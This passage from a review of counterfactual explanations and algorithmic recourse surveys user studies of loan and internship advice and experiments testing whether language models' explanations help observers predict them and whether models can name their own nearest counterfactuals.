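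The researchers drew the ideal profiles from a pool of 4,057 they had collected beforehand. For each participant, they picked one profile with as few differences as possible, one at the smallest L1 distance and three at random. They ruled out changes that are impossible or extremely rare, such as losing a degree. Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The researchers dropped 72 plans that included a change the participant considered impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations. They then fitted flexible curves that allowed for differences between participants.

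| Rating | By number of changed features | By L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanation | No relationship (*p* = 1.00) | No relationship (*p* = .347) |
| Would carry it out | Highest for the fewest changes, then flat (*p* < .001) | Highest at the smallest distances, then flat (*p* < .001) |

The participants' comments help explain why nearer plans weren't more acceptable. One person learned that the ideal profile had two to four hours of telework a day instead of zero to two, wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest possible rating. Another, whose only difference was a university degree instead of a junior college one, wrote "That's it?" A tiny change can make a refusal look unreasonable because it implies that the lender turned someone away over something trivial. A near miss doesn't prove that a rule is arbitrary, since any cutoff leaves some people just below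 it, but an applicant who sees only the small difference, and not the score it contributed to, has little reason to think the rule is sensible.

Large changes sometimes had the opposite effect. One plan changed ten features and turned an ordinary employee into a president. The participant wrote "The career is too different" and gave the explanation a 7. Another participant's plan included a doctorate and two side jobs, among other changes. That participant wrote "Because I realize how much I'm not enough" and gave the explanation a 5.

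The sceptics were right, though, because none of these differences was the reason for the refusal. The hidden rule rejected any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third. The people in the ideal profiles qualified because they earned at least a third more than the participant, but the profiles didn't mention income. Tominaga and colleagues left it out so that the plans wouldn't all recommend a raise. Someone who only followed the advice to telework more would have been refused again. The plans therefore weren't valid counterfactuals in the sense used elsewhere in this literature, and the experiment didn't test whether people accept a near counterfactual that gives the true reason. Participants might well have found "You would have got the loan if your income had been a third higher" reasonable.

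It also shows why acceptance is a poor measure of usefulness. The person who gave a 7 accepted a false account of the decision and was less able to contest the decision than the person who wrote "That's it?" If near counterfactuals make people suspicious of bad reasons, that makes them more useful to anyone who wants to challenge a decision.

The results for willingness to act support the nearness hypothesis better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Tominaga and colleagues write that their findings cast doubt on the usual assumption, since willingness stopped falling beyond a certain distance. But willingness was highest at the smallest distances, which are what a search for the nearest counterfactual aims for. If even the nearest counterfactual is beyond the point where willingness levels off, a method could probably accept some extra distance in return for a more plausible or more robust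 counterfactual without making people less willing to act.

It is less clear whether people cared about distance itself. The researchers analysed the number of changes and the L1 distance in separate models, but a plan that changes more features usually also has a larger total distance. Many comments were about the number of changes. "There are too many items to clear", wrote one participant, and another didn't want "to change various things just to apply for a loan". Others liked a plan because it was easy, and one would change their working hours "in a heartbeat". A test that kept the number of changes fixed could show whether distance matters on its own.

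Opposite reactions may also have cancelled out in the flat average for acceptance, since the models showed differences in how participants rated the plans. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Tominaga's group in which people who found a recommendation more reasonable were much more likely to accept the decision in the end. Ease of acting on the recommendation was associated with acceptance only when the recommendation was hard to act on.

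### Letting people say what is hard to change

People may agree that smaller changes are better but disagree about which changes are small. Choudhury and colleagues tested this with the personally weighted distance described earlier, using imaginary loan applications with five features: income, credit score, employment type, education and the amount requested.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers each saw 20 refused applications with two counterfactuals for each. One was nearer by unweighted, range-scaled L1 distance, and the other was nearer once the researchers weighted the features by their own guesses about how hard each was to change. Participants chose the one nearer by unweighted distance about 64% of the time, and the one that changed fewer features about 69% of the time.

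Choudhury and colleagues present these figures as evidence that plain proximity captures preferences badly. The figures are also modest evidence for the nearness hypothesis, since chance would have given 50% and plain distance beat the researchers' guesses by nearly two to one. The guesses failed partly because participants disagreed widely about difficulty. For example, one participant ranked credit score second of the five features, and another ranked it last.

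In the main study, 41 people in the United States each did two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between two counterfactuals for each of 25 refused applications, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each person's weights. The second interview tested three hypotheses.

The main finding was that people prefer counterfactuals that are near when distance is measured with their own weights. Each participant saw 15 new pairs, in which one counterfactual was nearer by unweighted distance and the other by that person's weighted distance. Participants chose the one nearer by their own weighted distance 80.2% of the time, and only 2 of the 41 chose the other in most of their pairs. The weights came from the first interview and the choices from the second, so the weights were not fitted to the choices they predicted.

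People's choices agreed with plain distance almost two-thirds of the time in the pilot but only about a fifth of the time in the main study. This is mostly because the pilot compared plain distance with the researchers' guesses, while the main study compared it with each person's own weights. Both studies used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed. Across all possible pairs, plain and personal distance would often pick the same counterfactual, so personal weights would have a smaller advantage.

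Another hypothesis was that people have a limit for each feature, beyond which they reject a counterfactual however good the rest of it is. To find these limits, an interviewer took the counterfactual a participant had chosen and made it more demanding. If a participant preferred raising their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less, the interviewer offered $6,000, then $6,500, until they switched to the alternative or rejected both. One participant wouldn't accept a credit score above 780 because reaching one would take years of on-time payments. Another put the limit for income at a 20% rise, since anything more would need a new job.

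Limits like these could help explain the car-loan results. Once a plan requires more than someone would ever consider doing, making it more demanding can't lower their willingness much further.

The last hypothesis, that people prefer round numbers, failed. Participants chose between versions such as an income of $5,257.29 and one of $5,500, and picked the rounded version 50.64% of the time. One participant preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". So an exact threshold probably doesn't need rounding to appeal to people, at least when there are only five features to read.

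Choudhury and colleagues combined the two successful hypotheses into a model called AWP (acceptability and weighted proximity). It discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of the person's limits, then predicts that they will choose the nearest of the rest by their own weights. The researchers report an accuracy of 84.37%, which they describe as a 34% improvement on proximity. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The accuracy is 27 correct predictions out of 32, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 93% if the choices were independent. The 32 cases also came from the same interviews that had suggested the model, so the researchers acknowledge that it may be overfitted. The 34% improvement is relative to the 63% from the pilot, which involved different people and different pairs. The 80.2% from the main study is better evidence because it is based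 on 615 choices between the two kinds of distance.

Only 32 of the 369 cases left two acceptable counterfactuals to compare on distance. In the other 337, at least one of the two exceeded the person's limits. That may be partly because the interviewers kept making the counterfactuals more demanding, but it suggests that a lender could do a lot of good just by asking applicants what they can't change.

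People also seem to find it easier to set limits than to state priorities. Budde and colleagues report that in a study by Koh and others, people benefited more from ruling out changes or setting ranges than from ranking features. Setting limits reduced frustration, and setting priorities took more mental effort. However, in computational tests by Budde and colleagues, letting each person exclude features could make the remaining advice much less plausible, or leave no change that would reverse the decision.

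Before these interviews, little evidence about personal weights came from the people whose preferences the weights were supposed to describe. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* had used three research assistants, who pretended to be users with assigned preference scores. Such a test can show whether a method respects the scores, but not whether real people have preferences of that kind. The 41 interview participants expressed their own preferences, but about imaginary applications, and the researchers had recruited them largely through a university and personal contacts.

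### Comparing computed distance with ratings

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether people rate nearer counterfactuals higher when they aren't choosing between them. The researchers generated 85 counterfactuals: 30 for a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, 30 for one that predicts obesity levels and 25 for one that predicts heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a quality score and compared it with seven computed metrics, including L1 distance and the number of changed features.

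Across all 85 counterfactuals, neither distance nor sparsity correlated noticeably with quality (less than 0.1 in either direction). The trust score was the only metric that correlated reliably with quality (0.31). It measures how much closer a counterfactual is to training cases of its new class than to those of any other class.

The results differed between datasets, which the overall figure doesn't show. For mushrooms, distance and sparsity had moderate to strong negative correlations (−0.38 to −0.64) with ratings of detail and satisfaction and with overall quality. The researchers concluded that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, most correlations were positive. The clearest involved metrics such as diversity and completeness, which is the share of the model's most important features that a counterfactual changes. The researchers interpreted this as a preference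 for more comprehensive explanations. For heart disease, none of the correlations were reliable.

These preferences may run in the opposite direction to the one the researchers report. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the correlations use the raw numbers, a negative correlation means that people gave better ratings to larger changes, and the conclusions about mushrooms and obesity levels are both reversed. The published averages look like raw numbers. Understandability has the lowest average of the five ratings, at 1.87, and if higher meant better, that would be surprisingly bad for a short table with the changes highlighted. The finding that distance has no consistent relationship with ratings holds whichever way the scale runs.

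The design also made a relationship with distance hard to detect. All 85 counterfactuals came from one generator, which looks for inputs close to both the original and typical members of the new class. If it succeeded, participants saw few counterfactuals that were needlessly far away. Comparing near counterfactuals only with each other will produce a weak correlation even if people would strongly dislike distant ones.

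With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but could easily have missed one of 0.3. The researchers argue that a metric with such a weak correlation would be of little use as a substitute for human ratings. That is fair, but the nearness hypothesis could hold even if distance were only one of many influences on ratings, and 0.3 would be a respectable correlation for one of many. The study also tested 126 correlations, across seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets, so about six would look reliable by chance even if none were real.

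Combining the metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and on average every kind that gave usable results predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean. Poor predictions are partly to be expected with so few examples. Still, the study provides no evidence that people would like the method that ranks highest on such metrics.

### Preferring practical suggestions

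In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) compared Wachter and colleagues' plain search for the nearest counterfactual with CARE, a method designed to give more practical results. CARE also requires counterfactuals to resemble real data, keeps related features consistent and respects limits on what can change. The researchers showed 135 people counterfactuals from both methods for a fictional person called Charlie, who had either failed a course or earned less than $50,000 a year, and 113 of them preferred CARE.

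CARE's large lead is weaker evidence against nearness than it seems, because CARE had other advantages. It gave five suggestions, compared with one from Wachter and colleagues' method. Spreitzer and colleagues also showed everyone CARE first, so that people would judge it without being influenced by the other method.

The plain method's suggestions often changed only Charlie's age. For the course, it proposed making Charlie younger, and participants rated CARE better on every measure, including realism. For income, it proposed making Charlie older, which happens without any effort. In that case, the methods differed reliably only in whether people thought the number and variety of suggestions were right, and the plain method was slightly ahead on realism. So people seem to have objected to impossible advice and to getting only one suggestion. The study doesn't show that they would have objected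 to the nearest of the possible counterfactuals.

When nearness means something other than distance between features, people still care about what they can do. In Butz, Hommersom and colleagues' *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* (2022), 49 people chose between a direct cause of an outcome and a more distant cause that was easier to act on. For example, they chose whether it was more useful to hear that a person wouldn't have heartburn if they "had less stomach acid" or if they "ate a banana". Each person later said which factors were easiest to change, and the researchers used those answers to decide which option was more actionable.

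Participants chose the more actionable explanation in 402 of 637 answers. The preference was strongest for heartburn, at 70%, followed by car accidents at 64%. For loans it was 57%, which could have been chance (*p* = .06). So an explanation that names a cause closer to the outcome isn't automatically more useful to people, and may be less useful if they can't control that cause. The study did not vary the size of the changes.

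### What goes with satisfaction

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, looked for the qualities that satisfied people most. They used ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations by 196 people, after excluding 10 others for careless answers. Participants rated overall satisfaction and seven qualities, including feasibility, completeness, fairness and trust (believing that the changes would bring about the outcome).

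Together, the seven ratings accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility and trust mattered most. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point on either one, on a six-point scale, was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Understandability had a slightly negative association, but the question was only about whether people understood the wording, and most did.

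Distance wasn't among the predictors, so the study doesn't directly test the nearness hypothesis, but it suggests how nearness might matter. A raise of £8,000 sounds more feasible than one of £15,000, so a nearer counterfactual could satisfy people by seeming more feasible. But it could also seem less trustworthy, as it did to the people in the car-loan study who couldn't believe that such a small change would have made a difference. These effects would partly cancel out, which may be one reason why the relationship between distance and satisfaction is so inconsistent.

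The ratings can't establish what causes satisfaction, because the same people gave all of them at the same time. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on every quality. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the data, reports that nearly all the qualities correlated with each other, and suggests that people rate an explanation as a whole.

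Domnich and colleagues also question whether people want the shortest possible explanation. They cite a study by Zemla and others in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, and another in which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes. Those explanations weren't counterfactuals, and agreeing that five things contributed to an event takes much less effort than changing five things to get a loan. An applicant could reasonably want a full explanation of why the loan was refused and a short list of changes to make.

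### When the preferred advice is worse

People can also prefer advice that serves them badly. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added a star. Counsellors could recommend up to four courses over three semesters. They had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay rent. The counsellors earned a small bonus, which was larger for faster plans.

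In the main experiment, 100 people saw two kinds of feedback on different tasks. One was a counterfactual, the nearest set of skills that the model would have accepted. The other was a list of "reason codes", which named the three most important skills in order but didn't say how much of each the student needed. The model that produced the feedback didn't include the course timetable. On some tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. On others, those courses would take three, although one of the seven successful combinations would have taken two.

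A later experiment with 102 people compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals, the nearest one and one other. The numbers of semesters in the table are averages over successful applications only.

| Feedback | Students accepted | Semesters if the timetable fitted | Semesters if it clashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
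| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| Reason codes, same experiment | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

No more students were accepted with the nearest counterfactual than with the reason codes. When the timetable clashed with its advice, successful students lost almost half a semester by following it. Most counsellors had copied the advice. Even so, 74% of counsellors said they preferred the counterfactual, mainly because it was specific. In another experiment, people preferred a bar chart of each skill's importance to the reason codes by a similar margin, and again did no better with it.

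Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points. If one of them fitted the timetable, students also finished sooner than with reason codes, after 2.13 semesters instead of 2.34. If neither did, the successful students finished later. Upadhyay and colleagues give more weight to speed than to acceptance when they argue that counterfactuals may be the wrong approach. But their averages leave out students who never got in, and in this experiment there were more of those among students given reason codes. Getting an internship a semester late is presumably better than not getting one at all.

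No group saw only a farther counterfactual, so the experiments don't show that the nearest one was worse than others. They do show a weakness of any single counterfactual, which is that its distance function can only include what the data contain, and people tend to follow it even when they have information that the model lacks. The counsellors with clashing timetables needed the one combination of courses that took two semesters, whether or not it was the nearest. This is another reason to offer several different counterfactuals, especially when applicants' circumstances vary in ways that the lender can't see.

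### What people actually do

None of these studies observed anyone acting on a counterfactual in their own life. The car-loan participants said what they would do about a hypothetical loan. Interview participants chose between changes to imaginary applications, and the counsellors picked courses for fictional students. Players in the Alien Zoo did act on the advice they received, but only by feeding imaginary aliens.

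*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) noted that research on recourse still lacked an evaluation on real users. It said this would require a realistic situation in which people feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their lives. Such situations are hard to stage ethically, but they arise every day in lending. A lender could randomly give some refused applicants the nearest feasible counterfactual and others a farther one with the same number of changes. It could then record who reapplied, what they had changed and whether they got the loan.

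That would also show whether willingness leads to success. People say they are most willing to make the smallest changes, but those may not be enough if the lender updates its model before they reapply.

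## Tests with language models

In the experiments so far, the counterfactual was usually the explanation. Researchers also use nearby counterfactuals to test other kinds of explanation. They show observers a model's decision, with or without an explanation, and ask what the model would decide in a slightly different case. If observers predict better with the explanation, they have learned something from it about how the model decides.

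A good test includes some questions where the output stays the same. If every question reversed the decision, an observer could get full marks by always predicting a change. For example, the lender who refuses our applicant at an income of 30 would also refuse at 31, and an observer who expects an approval at 31 has misunderstood the rule.

Large language models make these experiments easy to run because they can make the decision, explain it in ordinary language and act as the observer. They also allow a new kind of test, in which a model has to name the nearest counterfactual to its own decision.

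### How much an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score an explanation by the share of an observer's mistakes that it removes. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ is the accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose an observer predicts the lender's decisions on ten altered versions of an applicant. Knowing only that the lender refused the original applicant, the observer gets six right. After reading an explanation, the observer gets eight right. The explanation removed two of the four mistakes, so the gain is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. An explanation that led to perfect predictions would have a gain of 1, and one that reduced the correct predictions to five would have a gain of −0.25.

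The main experiment covered 18 language models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company, and explained their answers. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original case and a test case. In six datasets, the two cases differed in at most two features (a Hamming distance of at most 2). The seventh contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups of people or animals. Five language models served as the observer.

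On average, explanations from all 18 models helped observers make better predictions, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%. For Qwen 3 32B, the observers' average accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, a gain of 10.26 points out of the 28.82 available, or about 36%. But some explanations made predictions worse, such as those from Gemma 3 12B in the car dilemmas, where the gain was −30%.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, and most of the benefit remained. Averaged by family, the gains were 28% to 33% with the replacements and 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have information about their own reasons that isn't available to an outsider. But an observer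 can apparently learn most of what is useful from any competent account of, for example, which symptoms point to heart disease.

The observers also tended to predict too many changes, and explanations reduced this error. When the explained model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B as an observer wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on the observer.

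Some explanations were seriously misleading. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", but they didn't require that the observers predict correctly without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

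### How far an explanation reaches

Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tested how the gain depends on the distance between the original case and the test case. They explained the decisions of one model, Qwen3-32B, to four observers, using 500 pairs from each of six datasets. They set the maximum distance at 1, 3 or 5 changed features. The normalized gain fell each time the maximum rose.

This fits the argument that an explanation of one decision gives mostly local knowledge. An applicant who hears that their debt was too high for their income learns something about how the lender treats people with similar finances, but much less about how it treats a retired millionaire.

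The evidence for the decline is weak, though. It comes from only one model's explanations, and that model was also one of the four observers. Each range also includes the narrower ones, so a maximum distance of 5 includes pairs that differ in only one feature. Suppose the gain were 40% at a distance of 1 and 20% at every other distance. If a tenth of the pairs in the widest range were at a distance of 1, that range would average about 22%. The averages would fall as the range widened, even though the gain was the same at every distance above 1.

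The original cases may also have differed between the ranges. In the main experiment, the researchers used a case only if at least ten others lay within the maximum distance. If they kept that rule here, the narrowest range would contain mostly typical people, because an unusual person rarely has ten neighbours who differ in only one feature. The wider ranges would include more unusual people, whose decisions may be harder to explain however near the counterfactual is.

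The formula for normalized gain could also produce part of the decline. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 90% has a normalized gain of 50%, while one that raises it from 60% to 70% has a normalized gain of 25%. If distant cases are harder to predict without an explanation, the normalized gain falls even when the explanation adds just as many correct answers.

The distance measure is also crude. The researchers sorted numbers into bands and counted any move between bands as one change, so moving a heart patient from under 40 to over 60 counts the same as moving them to the next band.

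Even a perfect version of this test would show only how far from the original case an explanation stays useful, not which counterfactual explains that case best. The explanations were ordinary prose, and no observer compared a near counterfactual with a far one. Making that comparison directly would be inexpensive with language models as observers.

### Why test cases can be too far or too near

Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue against very distant test cases with an example from Yanda Chen and others. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, even an observer who understands the explanation perfectly has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A wrong prediction could therefore come from lacking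 this information, even if the explanation was accurate.

Test cases can also be too near. Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, which can miss how features work together. Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least 35 and has spent at least three years in the job. Our applicant, with an income of 30 and two years in the job, would still be refused after any single change. A false explanation that neither income nor time in the job matters would therefore pass every test that changes only one of them, but fail a test that raises both to the lender's minimums.

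Changing one feature alone can also produce cases that almost never occur. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied an earlier method to the employee data, it produced an employee who had been promoted to an executive position but still earned under $3,000 a month. They therefore chose their test cases from the data. Changing two features was a compromise that let them test some interactions while staying close to what the explanation was about.

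### Test questions in ordinary language

Slightly rewording a question in ordinary language can greatly change its meaning. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of altering yes-or-no general knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Language models wrote three of the sets of altered questions. The other four came from linguistic rules, such as changing "all" to "some", replacing a key term with a related one, or denying an assumption in the question.

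Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers to the altered questions, before and after seeing its explanation of the original answer. The table shows how often they were right, based on 100 questions of each type.

| Altered questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Assumption denied | 36% | 40% |
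| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. By the formula above, that is a normalized gain of about 5%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found much larger gains with language models as observers, though the tasks were different. The participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

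When an altered question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, many participants got it right by assuming that the answer would stay the same, so the explanation could add little. Near test questions can therefore make a good explanation look useless, as distant ones can. Normalizing the gain partly corrects for this, but it can also change which questions look most informative. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points on questions that denied an assumption and by 2 points on questions that changed a quantifier. The normalized gains were 6% and 11%, respectively, because people made so few mistakes with the changed quantifiers. With 100 questions per type, neither ranking is reliable.

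Hong and Roth also used two language models as observers. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The best type of test question depended on the observer. Questions that replaced a key term most often gave the largest gain for the weaker observer, while questions that changed a quantifier were among the best for the stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, their predictions matched a language model's only about 60% of the time, compared with around 50% expected by chance. Results with model observers, including those on distance, may therefore not hold for people.

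Their second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used randomly chosen questions about the same Wikipedia passage as tests, rather than edits of the original question. The observer, GPT-5-mini, had to predict the exact words of the answer from the model being explained. When the observer saw the step-by-step reasoning behind the original answer, its share of exact predictions rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on which of three models it was predicting. Short justifications that the models wrote after answering raised the share by only 3 to 4 points.

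Explanations can evidently help with questions worded very differently from the original, at least when the subject is the same. In one example, the model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. The test question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The explanation had practically answered the test question, which matters more here than how many words the two questions share. Much of the benefit came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped the observer predict the other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the rate of exact predictions by 24 points for its own answers and by about 18 for the others'.

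### Asking a model for its own nearest counterfactual

A language model can also supply counterfactuals for its own decisions. A doctor whose assistant model rates a patient at high risk of heart disease might ask it what would have changed the rating to low, and be told a blood pressure of 110. This takes one question and no search program, but the answer is useful only if the model really would have given a low rating at that blood pressure.

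Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such answers in a setting where they could work out the nearest counterfactual exactly. They built three small datasets containing every combination of a few features:

- 1,920 people described by age and education, for predicting whether income exceeds $50,000;
- 1,600 houses described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, for predicting whether the price exceeds $1.5 million;
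- 1,936 patients described by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, for predicting heart disease.

Researchers asked each of seven models to classify every case in a dataset, which revealed the model's entire decision boundary on that dataset. Then they asked the model to revise each case so that its own answer would change. In one version the model could make any revision, and in the other it had to make the smallest one that would work. For the second version, they told the models to measure distance with Gower's distance, which scales each change by the feature's range and averages the results.

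They checked each revised case by looking up how the model had classified it when given that case separately. They also calculated the excess distance of each valid counterfactual, which is its distance from the original minus the distance of the nearest valid one. An excess of 0 means that the model found a nearest counterfactual. The largest possible distance between two cases is 1. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven models.

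| Dataset | Valid, any revision | Excess distance | Valid, smallest revision | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any revision, their revisions nearly always changed their answer but were much larger than necessary. Asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That house had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. This is like telling our applicant that an income of 450 would have been enough, which is true but gives them almost no idea of where the threshold is.

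When asked for the smallest revision, the models usually made changes too small to cross the boundary. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with 67% of its revisions valid on the income data, and the lowest rate was about 10%. On average, the models found a nearest counterfactual in 15% of cases, compared with 3% when they could make any revision.

The low excess distances in the last column make the models look better than they were. A small revision can cross the boundary only if the original case was already close to it, and then it can't overshoot by much. A model that made a tiny change to every case, regardless of where its boundary was, would also have low validity and low excess distance. The share of nearest counterfactuals is a better guide because it includes the failures. By that measure, o3 did best on the house prices, with 24%.

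For someone who wants recourse, a change that falls short is worse than one that goes too far, because an applicant who makes the change is refused again. It is also worse for someone who wants to understand the decision, because the counterfactual is false, while the distant ones were true, though not very informative. So asking a language model for the nearest counterfactual without checking the answer can be harmful. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the true nearest counterfactuals more useful than the distant ones, because nobody used either.

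### Why the models missed

Inconsistent decisions, which could leave a model without a clear boundary, don't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failures on the income data. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the question in 50 ways and found that 91.4% of the model's invalid counterfactuals were invalid under every wording.

The answers did vary in a narrow band around the boundary, where the nearest counterfactuals lie. A person who receives an exact nearest counterfactual from a language model may therefore see the answer change back when they rephrase the question. Adding a margin beyond the boundary would help, as it does when a lender retrains its model.

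Difficulty with the distance function is not the main explanation either. When the researchers showed o3 a house and four others, it picked the nearest of the four in all 1,000 trials. The two DeepSeek-R1 models were right at least 98% of the time. The four models that don't reason at length before answering were right only 58% to 72% of the time, so difficulty with arithmetic may have hurt their performance.

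The models seemed unable to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning about house prices. The reasoning compared distances correctly but never addressed how the model would classify the revised house. The model often wrote as if another model, which it couldn't inspect, would make the decision. Written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects an answer, but here it is consistent with the results.

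The researchers then gave the same model a six-step plan that required it to propose at least five revisions, predict its own answer to each and choose the smallest one it expected to work. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. The model now tried to predict its own answers, but it was often wrong.

The general pattern held with 20 other wordings of the request and three other distance functions, though the researchers ran these checks only with Llama 3.3 70B. The comparison of distance functions is hard to interpret because the researchers say they used the house-price data, but the row for Gower's distance repeats the figures for the income data.

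All seven models came out before May 2025, and much stronger ones have followed. Within the group, stronger models did not do consistently better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern for prose explanations in later models. The gain from explanations rose with size among small models, from 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36% for Qwen 3 32B, but not among the leading commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28%, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 34%. These results don't show whether newer models are better at finding their own nearest counterfactuals, because the models were asked to explain decisions, not revise inputs.

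### Checking the answers

These failures occurred when models had to answer at once. Researchers can still find the nearest counterfactual to a language model's decision, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues did for every case by asking the model to classify every possible input. This is practical only when there are no more than a few thousand possible inputs.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) also found that counterfactuals from language models don't always change the output, so they had the model generate several varied candidates and tested each one. If each candidate independently had a 20% chance of changing the output, at least one of ten would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

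However, it is optimistic to assume that attempts are independent. An average success rate of 20% could also mean that the model always succeeds on the 20% of cases nearest the boundary and never on the rest, in which case generating more small revisions would not help. For cases far from the boundary, it may be better to ask for any valid revision and then move it back towards the original, checking the model's answer at each step. The search methods described earlier do much the same with other classifiers.

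It is unclear how often a model's counterfactuals are valid without such checks. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues say earlier research, including the study by Randl and colleagues, shows that they typically are. But *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), which Mayne, Kearns and colleagues cite as support, reports that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactual reasoning. The near-perfect validity in the table above may therefore be partly due to the task, since a model given two to four features and a list of permitted values can simply choose values at the opposite extreme.

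### Counterfactuals in text

Longer texts offer no such easy extreme, but the larger models did well on them in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative, then had to make a minimal edit to each review that would reverse its answer. It did the same after judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the simplest prompt, the smallest Llama model reversed its answer on 3% of reviews and the largest on 82%. For Qwen, the figures were 17% and 94%.

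These success rates are far above the 20% to 36% that models averaged on tables when they had to make the smallest revision. This is probably in part because a model can reverse the verdict on a film without locating its own decision boundary. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" throughout would change almost any classifier's answer. The models also made large edits, which left a wide margin for error. The largest Qwen model's edits averaged about 22% of a review's length.

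The study treats an edit as more minimal if it preserves more of the text, but doesn't claim that any edit was the smallest that would have worked. An edit that changes 22% of a review can therefore score well for closeness even if changing 2% would have been enough, and a model that returned the review unchanged would get a perfect closeness score.

The researchers then asked whether the models had edited the right words. People had already marked the parts of each text that supported the correct label. The measure, called evidence-supported modification precision, is

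ESMP = edits inside the marked parts / all edits

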